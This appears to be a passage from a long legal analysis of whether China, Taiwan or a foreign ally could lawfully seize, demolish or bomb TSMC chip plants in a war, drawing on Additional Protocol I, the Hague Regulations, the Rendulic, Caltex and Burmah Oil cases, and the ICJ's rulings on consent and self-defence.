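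The law also gives the state more power over property. The April 2026 draft let local governments requisition production facilities and equipment when reserves ran short, but required them to return the property after use. According to an Institute for the Study of War briefing reported by the news site Domino Theory, the final version adds expropriation, which implies broader control over civilian firms. One Taiwanese expert called this a "blank check" that could also cover foreign companies in China.

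Some observers connect China's mobilization law directly to Taiwan. Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026) quotes an official who linked the law to Xi Jinping's "historic mission of national unification". In *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026), Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service expects the law to matter most in a conflict over Taiwan, when Beijing could use technology companies to make up for military shortages.

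Chinese accounts are milder. Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, told China Military Online that the revision puts earlier reforms of the mobilization system into law and adapts it to modern warfare. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026) presents the law as protection for peace, although Domino Theory notes that the same editorial warns Taiwan's independence supporters of a sword hanging over their heads. The Polish institute OSW has less of an interest in the answer than all of these sources do. Its *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026) found no grounds for treating the changes as planning for a specific offensive in the near future, but saw them as part of long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States.

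Even on the most suspicious reading, the law is evidence that China can order military production, but not that it has decided to do so at any particular plant. Normally, the Standing Committee of China's legislature must decide on mobilization and the president must then issue the order. In an emergency, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures immediately if they report to the Standing Committee at the same time. Either way, someone must then assign a task to a particular factory. None of this has happened to a TSMC plant in Taiwan, which Beijing does not control.

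If a power to convert factories were enough to prove purpose, every factory in China would be a military objective, and so would many in the United States, where the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

The law could still produce the evidence an attacker needs. Article 47 requires organisations with military production tasks to stock equipment, write plans and hold regular drills. If American intelligence obtained such a plan, naming a captured fab and the chips it was to make, that would be strong evidence of intended military use. A general mobilization order would be weaker evidence because it would make military production more likely across the economy without showing which plants would do it.

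### War-sustaining objects

An attacker might argue instead that a captured plant would help China pay for the war. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, the official legal guide for American forces, accepts this kind of argument because it extends the definition of military objectives to objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The standard example is oil that the enemy exports to pay for weapons. As Just Security explains, the manual defends this reading by arguing that an object need not provide immediate gains or contribute to a specific military operation.

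The United States has long applied the idea. Union forces in the American Civil War destroyed cotton because the Confederacy sold it to buy arms, and from 2015 American aircraft bombed the Islamic State's oil trade and cash stores. The reading makes some sense. Everyone accepts that a refinery that fuels tanks is a military objective, and it can seem arbitrary to protect an oil terminal whose revenue pays for the tanks. Cutting off an enemy's money might also kill fewer people than fighting the army it pays for.

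Most states and commentators reject the American reading. They think the link between revenue and military action is too remote to be an effective contribution, since almost any productive activity in a country at war could be said to sustain the war. They also doubt that the advantage is definite, because the effect on an army of destroying an export facility depends on markets, the national budget and later procurement decisions. A government that loses oil revenue, for example, can borrow or cut pensions to buy the same missiles.

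The majority's objection is especially strong for a chip plant. Some countries get most of their budget from oil, so destroying the oil trade could plausibly stop the army's pay. But China has a large and varied economy, and one captured company's earnings would be a small part of what it could spend on a war.

The American theory might not cover a captured TSMC plant even if it were correct. Oil has buyers almost anywhere, but TSMC makes chips to order, and its customers could stop placing orders. McKinney criticises Flournoy's warning about the cost to the world economy because Flournoy seems to assume that the United States would go on buying chips from occupied Taiwan. If Western customers left, the plant would earn very little abroad. It might still supply Chinese carmakers and phone companies, but an attacker who relied on that would be justifying the strike by the plant's value to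 the economy in general rather than by the war revenue it earned.

The theory fits a Chinese attack on the plants much better than an American attack after China captures them. While Taiwan holds the plants, they bring in export earnings and pay taxes to a government that is fighting for its survival. A Chinese lawyer could quote the American manual on the first day of the war, so China would probably use the theory before the United States could apply it to a captured plant.

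### American law for large-scale war

Modirzadeh, in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (2025), describes a movement among American military lawyers preparing for war against a major power such as China. She calls it "LSCO lawyering", after large-scale combat operations, the military's term for such a war. These lawyers believe that the campaigns against terrorist groups led people to expect more restraint than the law requires, and more than an army could maintain in a war for national survival. They want commanders to follow the law of armed conflict without the extra limits that American policy added to it.

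The title comes from a 2020 speech by Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the army's top lawyer. He asked his audience to look at the law "as written in law, not in policy" and warned that "we must not tie our hands". According to a published account, the speech covered war-sustaining targets. Members of the movement present it as a modest clarification. Modirzadeh thinks it would reshape how the United States reads the law, giving more weight to speed and military discretion and less to outside scrutiny and the protection of civilians.

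Political pressure has pushed in the same direction. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement", the orders on when and how forces may fire. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses his department of deliberately weakening the posts and procedures meant to keep American forces within the law.

The written rules have not changed in the same way, and the department's manual still contains the war-sustaining passage. The latest revision appears to date from 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) describes its main change, a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on verifying targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues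 Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

For a captured fab, the movement would matter mainly in doubtful cases. A lawyer who values speed may accept weaker evidence of what the plant is making, or a less direct link between its chips and a weapon. But the definition of a military objective, which the manual itself treats as customary law, would still apply if the policy limits were removed. A commander who fully followed Pede's advice would still need evidence that China meant to use the plant for military purposes.

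### A long-run lead in computing

Some of the worry about TSMC is about China's future military strength and has little to do with the current war. McKinney suggests that if China can't develop its own substitutes for Western technology, it may conclude that seizing Taiwan's industry is the only way to get ahead in computing. The fear is that years of access to the best processors would give China better AI, which would eventually give it a stronger military.

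All of this could be true without making the fab a military objective. A definite advantage has to be concrete and perceptible at the time of the attack. Here the advantage would depend on China restarting the plant, keeping pace as the technology changed, training better AI systems and turning them into better weapons, while its rivals failed to keep up. Just Security's objection to revenue targets, that the supposed gain may never materialise during the conflict, applies even more strongly to a lead that might take ten years to build. The same goes for the fear that Chinese engineers would reverse-engineer the machines.

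A supporter could cite the American bombing of Vemork, Norway, in November 1943 as a precedent for attacking long-term weapons research. The plant made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, although Germany was years away from a bomb. The raid came long before the 1977 definition, but many people would want a modern attacker to be able to do the same. However, Vemork was supplying a known weapons programme at the time, and Germany had no comparable source of heavy water, so the plant's link to a weapon was clear even though the gain from bombing it was uncertain.

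A 2-nanometre fab could come to resemble Vemork if, in the second or third year of the war, it was making processors for an identified military AI programme and China had no other source of them. Destroying it could then offer a definite advantage even if the programme was still some way from producing a weapon. The fab's link to that programme would justify the strike, and a general hope of staying ahead of China would not add to the justification.

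A looser rule that let countries bomb a factory to prevent an enemy's future lead in AI would also give China a legal argument for bombing American data centres and TSMC's plants in Arizona as soon as a war began.

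## A government demolishing chip plants on its own territory

McKinney and Harris want Taiwan to destroy its own chip plants before China can take them. Taiwan probably wouldn't have to show that a plant it still held was a military objective. That test applies only to attacks, and blowing up one's own plant is probably not an attack in the legal sense.

If so, the law of armed conflict does little to protect the building. Other rules still protect the people in and around it, and TSMC may have a claim for compensation.

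### Violence against the adversary

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Taiwanese artillery fire on a Chinese beachhead would therefore be an attack, even though Taiwan was defending itself. Demolitions are harder to classify because it is unclear whether they are "against the adversary".

In *Understanding the Distinction Between Property Destruction Governed by Hague Article 23(g)* (Articles of War, 2024), Jeffrey Lovitky, a former US Army lawyer, argues that demolition falls outside the Protocol's definition of an attack. Until 1977, almost all destruction of property during fighting was covered by Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations, a 1907 international code for land warfare. It forbids an army to destroy the enemy's property unless the destruction is "imperatively demanded by the necessities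 of war". The Protocol then created separate rules for attacks. In Lovitky's view, these replaced Article 23(g) only for acts that meet the new definition, and the old rule still covers everything else.

Lovitky argues that control of the property decides which rule applies. The Protocol always uses "adversary" to refer to combatants, Lovitky says, so violence against the adversary must be aimed at enemy combatants or at things they control. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol describes an attack as "combat action". The main reason for combat is to contest control, so an army that blows up a building nobody is contesting is not engaged in combat.

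Lovitky's best argument is that if the test for a military objective applied to buildings in an army's own hands, the army could hardly ever demolish them. A military objective has to contribute to the enemy's military action, and a building the army itself holds ordinarily contributes nothing to the enemy. Yet armies routinely knock down such buildings to make a road to the front, put up fortifications or clear a field of fire. Lovitky concludes that the test never covered this kind of demolition.

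Oddly, this means an army may not bomb an ordinary house during an assault but may demolish the same house after capturing it, if military necessity is pressing enough. Lovitky thinks the treatment of civilians justifies the difference. An attacker may carry out a strike that it expects to kill some civilians, within limits, but an army demolishing a building may use only the force needed to move civilians away. For a fab with thousands of workers, that limit on force could matter more than the looser rule on property.

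Richard Jackson, a retired US Army colonel and law-of-war specialist, reaches a similar conclusion in Articles of War's *Motive and Control in Defining Attacks*. He thinks control is enough to take an object outside the attack rules, even if an army's possession of it is "temporary or tenuous". He also thinks an attack requires a motive to harm the adversary or other persons. His examples of destruction that isn't an attack include wrecking military equipment to keep the enemy from capturing it, which is close to demolishing a fab.

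The motive test suits Taiwan less well than the control test. Soldiers who cut down trees to clear a field of fire don't harm the enemy by felling them, whereas the purpose of demolishing TSMC's plants would be to leave China worse off. But Jackson and his co-authors, in a brief to the International Criminal Court, described attacks as acts meant to harm the adversary "through physical injury or destruction". Demolishing a Taiwanese factory before Chinese troops arrive would deny China something it hoped to take, but it would injure no Chinese soldier and destroy nothing that China holds.

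### Article 48 and the Ntaganda judges

Article 48 of the Protocol is the main textual obstacle to Lovitky's view. It requires the parties to a war to direct their "operations" only against military objectives. "Operations" is broader than "attacks", so the article appears to forbid demolishing any civilian building, whoever holds it. Lovitky replies that the article cannot be taken literally, because it would then prohibit recruitment, training and logistics.

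That reply is not very convincing. Recruitment isn't directed against anything, so Article 48 wouldn't forbid it even if read literally, but a demolition crew does direct its explosives against a particular building. Article 54(5) of the same Protocol provides a better answer. It lets a defender destroy even food and water supplies on its own territory in extreme need, and those supplies would seldom be military objectives. The drafters can hardly have meant Article 48 to forbid what they expressly allowed in Article 54(5).

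Lovitky also relies on Article 49(2), which applies the attack rules to a country's territory when an enemy controls it. He infers that they don't apply to territory the acting army controls. That inference is too broad, because if Chinese paratroopers landed in a city that Taiwan controlled, shelling them would plainly be an attack. Jackson more carefully separates control of the object from control of the surrounding territory. The drafting history doesn't settle the point. Ori Pomson, a former Israeli military lawyer, notes in Articles of War's *Ntaganda Appeals Chamber Judgment Divided on Meaning of “Attack”* that states disagreed over how the attack provisions should apply to acts in a party's own territory.

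In the case of Bosco Ntaganda, the International Criminal Court mostly failed to clarify the meaning of "attack". On 20 November 2002 a militia under Ntaganda attacked the Congolese town of Mongbwalu, according to Articles of War's *Symposium Intro*. His fighters then swept through the town, looting it and taking medical equipment from the hospital. In nearby Sayo they broke down a church's doors, dug trenches around it and lit a cooking fire inside. The trial judges convicted Ntaganda of many crimes, but not of attacking these two protected buildings. They thought that looting was not violence against the adversary and that the damage to the church came after the fighting.

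The prosecutor appealed and lost by four votes to one, but the majority did not agree on what an attack is. *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2021) took the narrow view that an attack means combat action. The judges pointed out that the 1977 treaties also use a broader term, "acts of hostility", which includes a party's demolition of objects under its own control. Those treaties forbid acts of hostility against important monuments, artworks and places of worship, but no such rule covers factories.

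*Separate opinion of Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa on the Prosecutor's appeal* (2021) treated the sweep through Mongbwalu as part of "one planned violent attack", because the militia had not yet overcome all resistance. Judge Eboe-Osuji thought an attack could take place outside active hostilities. Judge Ibáñez Carranza, who dissented, counted the preparation for combat and its immediate aftermath as part of an attack, according to the summary of opinions that the International Criminal Court (2021) published with its judgment.

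Lovitky accepts that, because of the views of these last three judges, the attack rules may govern destruction immediately after capture. That would matter if Taiwanese troops retook a fab from Chinese forces and blew it up within the hour. It matters little for a plant that Taiwan never lost, because the demolition would not be the last stage of an assault.

Ibáñez Carranza's broader reading could cover a wartime demolition, because she looked mainly at whether an act's foreseeable consequences included death or damage, and required a close link to the hostilities. But she was alone in wanting to reverse the trial judges, and the case was about hospitals and churches in enemy areas. Pomson criticises both her and Eboe-Osuji for starting from ordinary dictionaries rather than from the meaning "attack" has in the law of war. Under current law, Lovitky's conclusion is probably right, although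 some of his arguments for it are weak.

### Losing control of the plant

This conclusion could stop applying to Taiwan within hours. If Taiwanese engineers blew up a plant while Chinese troops were still 20 kilometres away, that would be a demolition rather than an attack. If Chinese soldiers had seized part of the site and the two sides were fighting over the rest, the rules on attacks would very likely apply. A Taiwanese missile fired at a plant that China had already captured would certainly be an attack, and Taiwan would need to show that the plant was a military objective.

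Hidden charges that went off after Chinese troops took over a plant would probably count as an attack too, even if Taiwanese engineers had laid them while Taiwan still held it, because the violence would be against a site under the adversary's control and would endanger anyone inside. This affects the design of the automatic mechanism that McKinney and Harris suggested. A mechanism that fired when Taiwan confirmed an invasion would probably destroy plants that Taiwan still held, but one that fired only when enemy troops arrived at a plant might destroy it after Taiwan had lost control.

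If Taiwan demolished the plants during a crisis, before any fighting, the law of armed conflict would not apply. Only human rights law and domestic law would govern the decision.

### Whose property the Hague rule protects

Lovitky holds that Article 23(g) governs destruction that the attack rules don't cover. This works for the situations he has in mind, in which an army captures the enemy's buildings and then wants to destroy some of them. But Article 23(g) protects only "the enemy's property", so it doesn't cover Taiwan demolishing TSMC's fabs on its own territory. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, and its fabs in Taiwan are not enemy property from Taipei's point of view.

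The prosecutor in the Ntaganda case raised this same limit, arguing that the crime based on Article 23(g) in the court's statute was no substitute for a broad definition of "attack" because it did not protect property on the perpetrator's own side. Morrison and Hofmański accepted that the crimes might differ in scope, but they refused to broaden the meaning of "attack" to make up the difference, because judges must read the definition of a crime strictly.

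Another war crime is worded more broadly. The Nuremberg Charter and the statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal both refer to "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages, or devastation not justified by military necessity", without mentioning an enemy. *Military necessity* (Hayashi, 2017) treats large-scale destruction without military need as generally prohibited, and notes that destroying property need not involve attacking it. Someone could use that wording against a government that devastated its own towns. But Article 23(g) is one of the main sources of the prohibition, and applying the prohibition to a few factories that a government destroyed on its own soil to stop an invader would extend it considerably.

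Some of the property inside a fab might belong to the enemy. If a warehouse held finished chips that a mainland Chinese customer had paid for, Taiwan might need to satisfy Article 23(g) before destroying them. A Dutch or Japanese company's machines are not enemy property just because the company is foreign. Beijing's claim to Taiwan's territory does not make it the owner of the plants there, though it might argue that they belong to the Chinese nation.

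China would face a stricter rule than Taiwan if it captured the plants and later blew them up while retreating, largely because they would be enemy property to the Chinese army. If China was occupying the area, Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention would also forbid it to destroy property unless military operations made this absolutely necessary. Retreating Iraqi forces broke that kind of rule in 1991 when they set fire to Kuwait's oil wells.

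### Scorched earth and Article 54(5)

Governments have long claimed a right to ruin their own land rather than let an invader live off it. Article 54 of the Protocol limits that right by forbidding anyone to attack, destroy, remove or disable things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, food stores and drinking-water works, in order to deny sustenance to civilians or the enemy.

Article 54(5) allows a party defending its national territory against invasion to depart from the ban in territory it controls "where required by imperative military necessity". An invader can't use this exception, and the defender can't use it to bomb food supplies in an area the invader has already taken.

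The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Practice Relating to Rule 54* collects what military manuals say about a government destroying property on its own territory. Britain's manual gives the example of flooding low-lying land to slow an invading army. An Israeli manual of 1998 allowed a retreating army to leave scorched earth on its own sovereign territory "even at the cost of hurting the population identifying with it". Canada's manual, however, says the destruction should not leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. Switzerland's 1987 manual prohibits scorched-earth tactics.

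McKinney and Harris cite as a precedent Sweden's wartime threat to destroy its own iron mines. Sweden was also among the defenders of the exception at the drafting conference in 1975, where its delegate called scorched earth against an invasion "a deep-rooted practice which should be taken into account".

As far as civilian survival is concerned, a government allowed to destroy food and water may destroy chip plants more readily, because nobody starves without new processors. The permission to destroy food and water also helps show that the Protocol's drafters did not regard a defender's destruction of its own territory as inherently unlawful.

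But Article 54(5) is an exception only to the ban on destroying objects indispensable to survival. Chip plants aren't such objects, so Taiwan doesn't need the exception to demolish them. It would need the exception if its forces also wrecked a reservoir or a pumping station to deny the invader water. Canada's limit would then be sensible to follow, since the same water supplies the towns around the plants.

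Destroying a fab differs from burning grain in its military necessity. An invading army can eat captured grain the same week, so burning it may slow the advance, whereas a captured fab couldn't help any Chinese unit for months. If Taiwan had to prove imperative military necessity, it would often find destroying the fab harder to justify than burning the grain, even though civilians need the grain far more.

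Beijing would also argue that Taiwan has no "national territory" to defend. Taiwan could rely on the exception only as customary law. Still, it would be unfair to hold Taiwan's forces to the customary rules of war but deny them the defender's exception to those rules because Taiwan's statehood is disputed.

### What the commander knew

Taiwan may never have to prove military necessity under the law of armed conflict, but it should expect to have to explain its decision. A court might read the Hague rule more broadly than its wording suggests, and courts applying human rights or constitutional law would also ask why the government thought the destruction was necessary. In the best-known case on the question, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic and other commanders in 1948.

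In autumn 1944, Rendulic's army was retreating from Finland into Finnmark, the northernmost part of Norway. He believed that strong Soviet forces would pursue him overland and might also land behind him from the sea. His troops forced out the inhabitants and destroyed houses, roads, communications and anything else that might shelter or help the Soviets. The Soviet army stopped in the east of the province, so most of the destruction achieved nothing.

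The tribunal agreed that, in hindsight, there might have been no military need for it. But the judges said they had to assess the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They thought he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that urgent military necessity justified his decision. They acquitted him on this charge, though he went to prison for other crimes.

The precedent is less permissive than it may look. In 1946 the main Nuremberg tribunal had listed the order to clear and burn northern Norway among the evidence against Alfred Jodl, a senior officer at Hitler's headquarters. The 1948 judges also required that destruction not be an end in itself and that it have some reasonable connection with overcoming the enemy's forces. Canada's manual repeats that phrase. Lovitky's *Rules Governing Property Destruction Outside of the Attack and Occupation Contexts* (Articles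 of War, 2024) objects that the manual thus seems to drop the requirement that the necessity be imperative.

States have also disagreed about the word "imperative" in criminal law. Drafters disputed whether to drop it from the International Criminal Court's definition of the property crime, which refers only to "military necessity". The Pentagon's manual keeps the strict test for civilian objects but drops it for military objectives. Lovitky defends this, arguing that it would be strange to demand a stronger reason for demolishing an empty house than for an attack that kills three civilians. A general who demolished enemy property could therefore face different tests in different courts.

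Under the Rendulic approach, judges would consider what Taiwan's commander knew when ordering a fab's demolition. If Chinese forces were closing in on the fab and credible intelligence indicated that they would use it for weapons, the order would not become unlawful just because the invasion later failed.

The government's reason for demolishing a plant would have to be military, though, rather than economic, such as keeping China from getting rich, or political, such as carrying out a threat to look credible. Deterrence would have failed by the time Taiwan carried out the threat, so the government would need a reason that was still valid during the war, presumably that the plant would otherwise help Chinese forces fight.

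An automatic mechanism would make the threat to destroy the fabs believable, but it would be especially hard to defend under this test. The Nuremberg judges acquitted Rendulic because he had formed an honest judgment about the situation in front of him. A device that destroyed every fab as soon as Taiwan confirmed an invasion would leave no one to make that judgment. It would go off even if the landing was failing or the nearest Chinese soldier was on the other side of the island.

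Taiwan would also have to explain why it couldn't use a less destructive method. If ASML could disable the lithography machines remotely, or engineers could remove a few critical parts and the photomasks, the case for levelling the building would be much weaker. A commander could reply that China might repair the machines or replace the parts, but would need some basis for saying so.

### The people in and around the plant

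Taiwan has the same duties to its own people whether or not the demolition counts as an attack. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is part of Taiwan's domestic law, lets a government suspend some rights in a public emergency, but not the right to life.

In practice, this means Taiwan would have to plan the evacuation of each plant, warn the neighbours and confirm that the buildings were empty before setting off the charges. Killing technicians would be very hard to justify if a phone call and an hour's delay could have saved them. Delay is also dangerous if Chinese troops are close, and no court should demand a perfect evacuation under shellfire. But if Taiwan had planned the demolition for years without planning the evacuation, it could hardly use surprise as an excuse.

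The law of armed conflict supports the same conclusion. The Protocol's rule against excessive civilian harm covers attacks, and Lovitky notes that Article 23(g) contains no equivalent. But the Protocol also requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Jackson applies that duty to property an army has under its control. This duty and the right to life together probably require stricter protection of workers in a demolition than in an air strike, because Taiwan could order its own people to leave, while an attacker may be unable to get civilians out of an enemy factory.

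An automatic mechanism would again be a problem because fabs run day and night. If a signal confirmed an invasion at three in the morning, the demolition would begin with a full shift inside. Any lawful version would need a delay and someone with the power to stop the countdown if the building wasn't clear. The planners would also have to prevent a release of toxic chemicals into the surrounding districts.

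### Property rights and the right to compensation

Human rights treaties protect factories less than they protect people. The covenant contains no right to property. Taiwan's constitution protects property, but lets the legislature restrict rights when necessary to avert an imminent crisis. Taiwan's statutes on requisitioning and destroying property would determine who could order the demolition.

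The owners' best hope might be to accept that the government could lawfully destroy the plants, and to seek compensation. American and British courts reached opposite conclusions in two such cases, over oil facilities that were destroyed within about ten weeks of each other ahead of the Japanese advance.

The American case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). Caltex, Shell and other companies owned oil depots in the Pandacan district of Manila. On 25 December 1941, with Japanese forces advancing, the US Army wrote to the companies that it was requisitioning the depots and would handle any destruction. It commissioned an engineer from one of the companies as a first lieutenant to help. Caltex insisted on a receipt for its terminal and stocks, and got one written in pencil. The demolition was complete at 5.40 p.m. on 31 December, while Japanese troops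 were entering the city.

After the war the government paid for the petroleum and transport equipment that the army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The companies conceded that the army had been entitled to destroy the terminals, but sued under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. They won in the Court of Claims, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two.

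Chief Justice Vinson distinguished property that an army takes for its own use from property that it destroys only to keep the enemy from using it. He relied on an 1887 opinion about railway bridges that Union troops destroyed in the Civil War, and on the old rule that a city could pull down houses to stop a fire without paying their owners. The army had planned the demolition and called it a requisition, but this made no difference to him. The terminals had become "a potential weapon of great significance to the invader", and their owners had to bear the loss as one of the fortunes of war.

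Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, agreed that the army could choose to destroy the depots but thought that in such cases "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss". He argued that because the army had destroyed the depots to help win the war, it had used them for the common good as surely as if it had requisitioned food.

In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* in 1964, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a view closer to Douglas's. In 1942 the British commander had ordered the destruction of the company's oil installations near Rangoon, the day before the Japanese occupied the city. The judges agreed that the destruction was lawful, but held by three votes to two that the government had to pay for it because it had acted under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without any statute.

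The majority made an exception for battle damage. Lord Reid defined it fairly broadly, to include damage from either side's guns and the destruction of a bridge or building before the enemy captured it. The test was whether the disposition of the opposing forces had made the destruction inevitable or the government had chosen it as a precaution, regardless of exactly how near the enemy was. The exception did not cover the oil installations, because the government had deliberately destroyed them to deny Japan their resources. In the Manila case, the same kind of planning had not changed the outcome.

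Parliament reversed Burmah Oil's court victory with the *War Damage Act 1965*, which abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. The act covers destruction inside or outside the United Kingdom, "whether before or after the passing of this Act", so it applied to the company's claim.

### TSMC's shareholders and suppliers

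Neither decision binds a Taiwanese court, but they suggest how each side would argue. The government would cite Caltex and describe the fabs as potential weapons for the invader. TSMC could answer that a fab is much less useful to an advancing army than a fuel depot. Caltex's reasoning would fit less well if the government's real aim was to deny China a valuable industry after the war.

TSMC would want a court to follow Burmah Oil. A demolition system that Taiwan announced years in advance and installed in the factories would look like a deliberate precaution, whereas a hurried demolition during fighting at the factory gates would look more like battle damage. Taiwan's constitutional case law may also help the company, because it recognises a right to compensation for people who make a "special sacrifice" for the public good. Losing its most advanced factories to a government order would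 seem to qualify, although a court might hesitate to apply a peacetime doctrine during a war, when losses would be widespread.

In both countries' reasoning, using property is different from destroying it. If Taiwan's army took finished chips for its own drones or shipped machines abroad to keep them working, TSMC would have a stronger claim to compensation for those items than for the property the army destroyed. The United States made much the same distinction in Manila when it paid for vehicles and fuel but not for the terminals, although the demolition had destroyed some of that fuel.

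The claim would belong mainly to TSMC. Shareholders, most of whom are foreign, would ordinarily benefit only if the company recovered money. Foreign shareholders' governments would have trouble claiming on their behalf, because the International Court of Justice held in Barcelona Traction (1970) that a state generally can't sue over harm to a foreign company just because its nationals own shares in it.

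Foreign suppliers would be in a better position if they still owned something inside the plant. A machine that TSMC had bought from ASML would be TSMC's loss, but a toolmaker might own leased equipment, and a chip designer might own photomasks or unfinished wafers. Some investment treaties promise foreign owners compensation if a government's forces destroy their property, unless the destruction happened in combat or the situation required it. That exception would probably lead to the same dispute as in Burmah Oil, and an owner from a country without such a treaty couldn't claim this compensation.

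Even owners with a valid claim might never be paid. If China won, the government that owed the compensation would be gone, and Beijing would not want to pay for factories it had hoped to capture intact. If Taiwan won, its legislature would face an enormous bill while rebuilding the country, and could be tempted to cancel the claims retroactively, as Britain's Parliament did in 1965. Taiwan could reduce the uncertainty by passing a compensation law before any war, though a later legislature could repeal it. Ideally, the allies who would also benefit from denying China the plants would help fund the compensation.

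## A foreign ally striking the plants, with or without consent

Taiwan is fairly free to demolish a chip plant it controls, because it is acting on its own territory. The United States would need a legal basis for using force on the island before bombing the same plant. Taiwan's permission could provide one, and so could a Taiwanese request for help against an invasion. Without either, the United States would have very little legal basis for a strike.

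The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans force that targets another state's territory or independence or conflicts with the UN's purposes in any other way. An American lawyer might argue that bombing a factory neither takes territory nor overthrows a government. Britain made a similar argument after its navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission in 1946. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1949, and in 1986 repeated its warning that such a right of intervention "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

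Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its ports, attacking its oil installations and arming rebels. In its 1986 judgment, the court held that even protecting human rights could not justify destroying oil installations. Keeping TSMC out of Chinese hands is a less altruistic aim, and it could not justify a strike by itself either.

All of this assumes that Article 2(4) protects Taiwan, which Beijing denies. This section treats Taiwan as a state for now because that makes the rules on consent and self-defence easier to follow.

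### Permission to bomb a particular plant

A government can permit a foreign military to do things on its territory that would otherwise be illegal. The permission has to come from someone with the authority to give it, without coercion or fraud. The government must also actually express it, so the United States could not assume that Taiwan would have agreed if asked. If Taiwan approved a strike only afterwards, it would give up its right to complain, but the strike would still have been unlawful when it happened.

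Permission also has limits, as the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) shows. Congo had let Ugandan troops fight anti-Ugandan rebels near the two countries' border. In July 1998 President Kabila announced the end of all foreign military presence, but named only Rwanda's troops. Uganda argued that the statement did not apply to its forces, and that Congo had to formally denounce a security protocol before expelling them. The judges found the statement ambiguous, but held that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time without formalities and had done so by 8 August at the latest. They added that the consent had only ever covered action against rebels on the eastern border, but Ugandan forces had gone on to take towns and airports hundreds of kilometres away.

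If Taiwan let American aircraft use its airfields to attack Chinese ships, it would not thereby be letting them bomb its factories. And if Taiwan did agree in advance to an American strike on the plants, it could change its mind with a phone call while the bombers were in the air. The United States would then have to recall them. A workable agreement would name the plants, the circumstances and the officials on both sides who could cancel the strike. (Taiwanese law determines which official may sign it.)

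Taiwan's permission would not by itself make the strike lawful under the law of armed conflict. While Taiwan held the plant, the strike might not be an "attack" under Additional Protocol I, for the same reasons that a Taiwanese demolition probably isn't one. The ally would still have a duty to spare the people inside.

Taiwan's best-known public statement on the subject came on 8 May 2023, when reporters asked Chiu Kuo-cheng, then the defence minister, about Moulton's remark about blowing up TSMC. According to Taiwan News, he said that anyone who wanted to bomb a facility in Taiwan had exceeded the norms of defence, even if the purpose was defensive. He added that the armed forces were responsible for protecting Taiwan's people, materials and strategic resources, and would not tolerate it if others wanted "to bomb this or that". The commentator Hioe (2023) wrote that an American attack on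 TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan's military would resist it.

Chiu's colleagues were more concerned with how the story had spread. The premier said that Chinese social media had taken Moulton out of context, according to FTV News' *Congressman’s ‘bomb TSMC’ remarks taken out of context* (2023). Foreign Minister Joseph Wu blamed "China's cognitive warfare" for reports that many Americans supported the bombing, Liberty Times reported. In October 2022, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau had denied that anyone was planning to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. He was responding to a Bloomberg story, summarised by Taiwan News, about an alleged White House contingency plan.

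These were answers to journalists and legislators, not formal legal positions, and a later government could take a different view, especially if Chinese troops had already landed. But unless Taiwan says otherwise, the United States has no basis for claiming that it believed Taiwan consented.

### Whether a call for help covers the factories

An invasion would give the United States another possible basis for using force: collective self-defence, which means helping the victim of an armed attack to fight it off. In the Nicaragua case, the United States said it had been defending El Salvador. The International Court of Justice ruled that the victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help, and that the helper can't act "on the basis of its own assessment of the situation". These requirements are a serious problem for Colby's view that the fate of TSMC is "not just a Taiwanese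 decision".

Taiwan's request for help needs no particular form. Dutton and his co-authors note that Taiwan could make it privately or publicly and address it to any country willing to help. Taiwan's president might say only "help us defend the island" in a broadcast on the first night of the war, and American lawyers would then have to work out what the request covered.

A request from Taiwan for military help against an invasion would plainly cover sinking Chinese landing ships. It would probably also cover bombing a Taiwanese port where Chinese troops were unloading tanks, because nobody can repel an invasion without damaging some of the places the invader has taken. It would not cover a chip plant that TSMC was still running behind Taiwanese lines. Destroying that plant wouldn't stop Chinese troops, and the government that asked for help presumably wanted to keep its economy.

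A captured fab is a harder case. If it were making chips for the missiles China was firing at Taiwan, bombing it would resemble bombing the port, and a general request for help might be enough. If it were idle, the strike would only deprive China of something it might use later, and Taiwan might prefer to recapture the plant intact. The safest reading is that a request for help permits strikes on things the invader is using to fight, and that anything beyond this needs Taipei's separate consent.

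Force used in self-defence must also be necessary to end or repel the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it should not go far beyond what that requires. This proportionality test is different from the one that compares civilian harm with the advantage of a single strike. For comparison, Uganda's high command in the Congo case had listed five reasons for keeping its troops in Congo, one of which was to "deny the Sudan opportunity" to use Congolese territory against Uganda. The International Court of Justice called these aims "essentially preventative" and found that they did not fit the concept of self-defence.

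Supporters of a strike could fairly point out that Congo had not attacked Uganda, whereas China would have attacked Taiwan. That attack would give the United States a right to use defensive force that Uganda lacked, but not every action that hurts China would be defensive. Denying China the plants after the war is a preventive aim, much like Uganda's.

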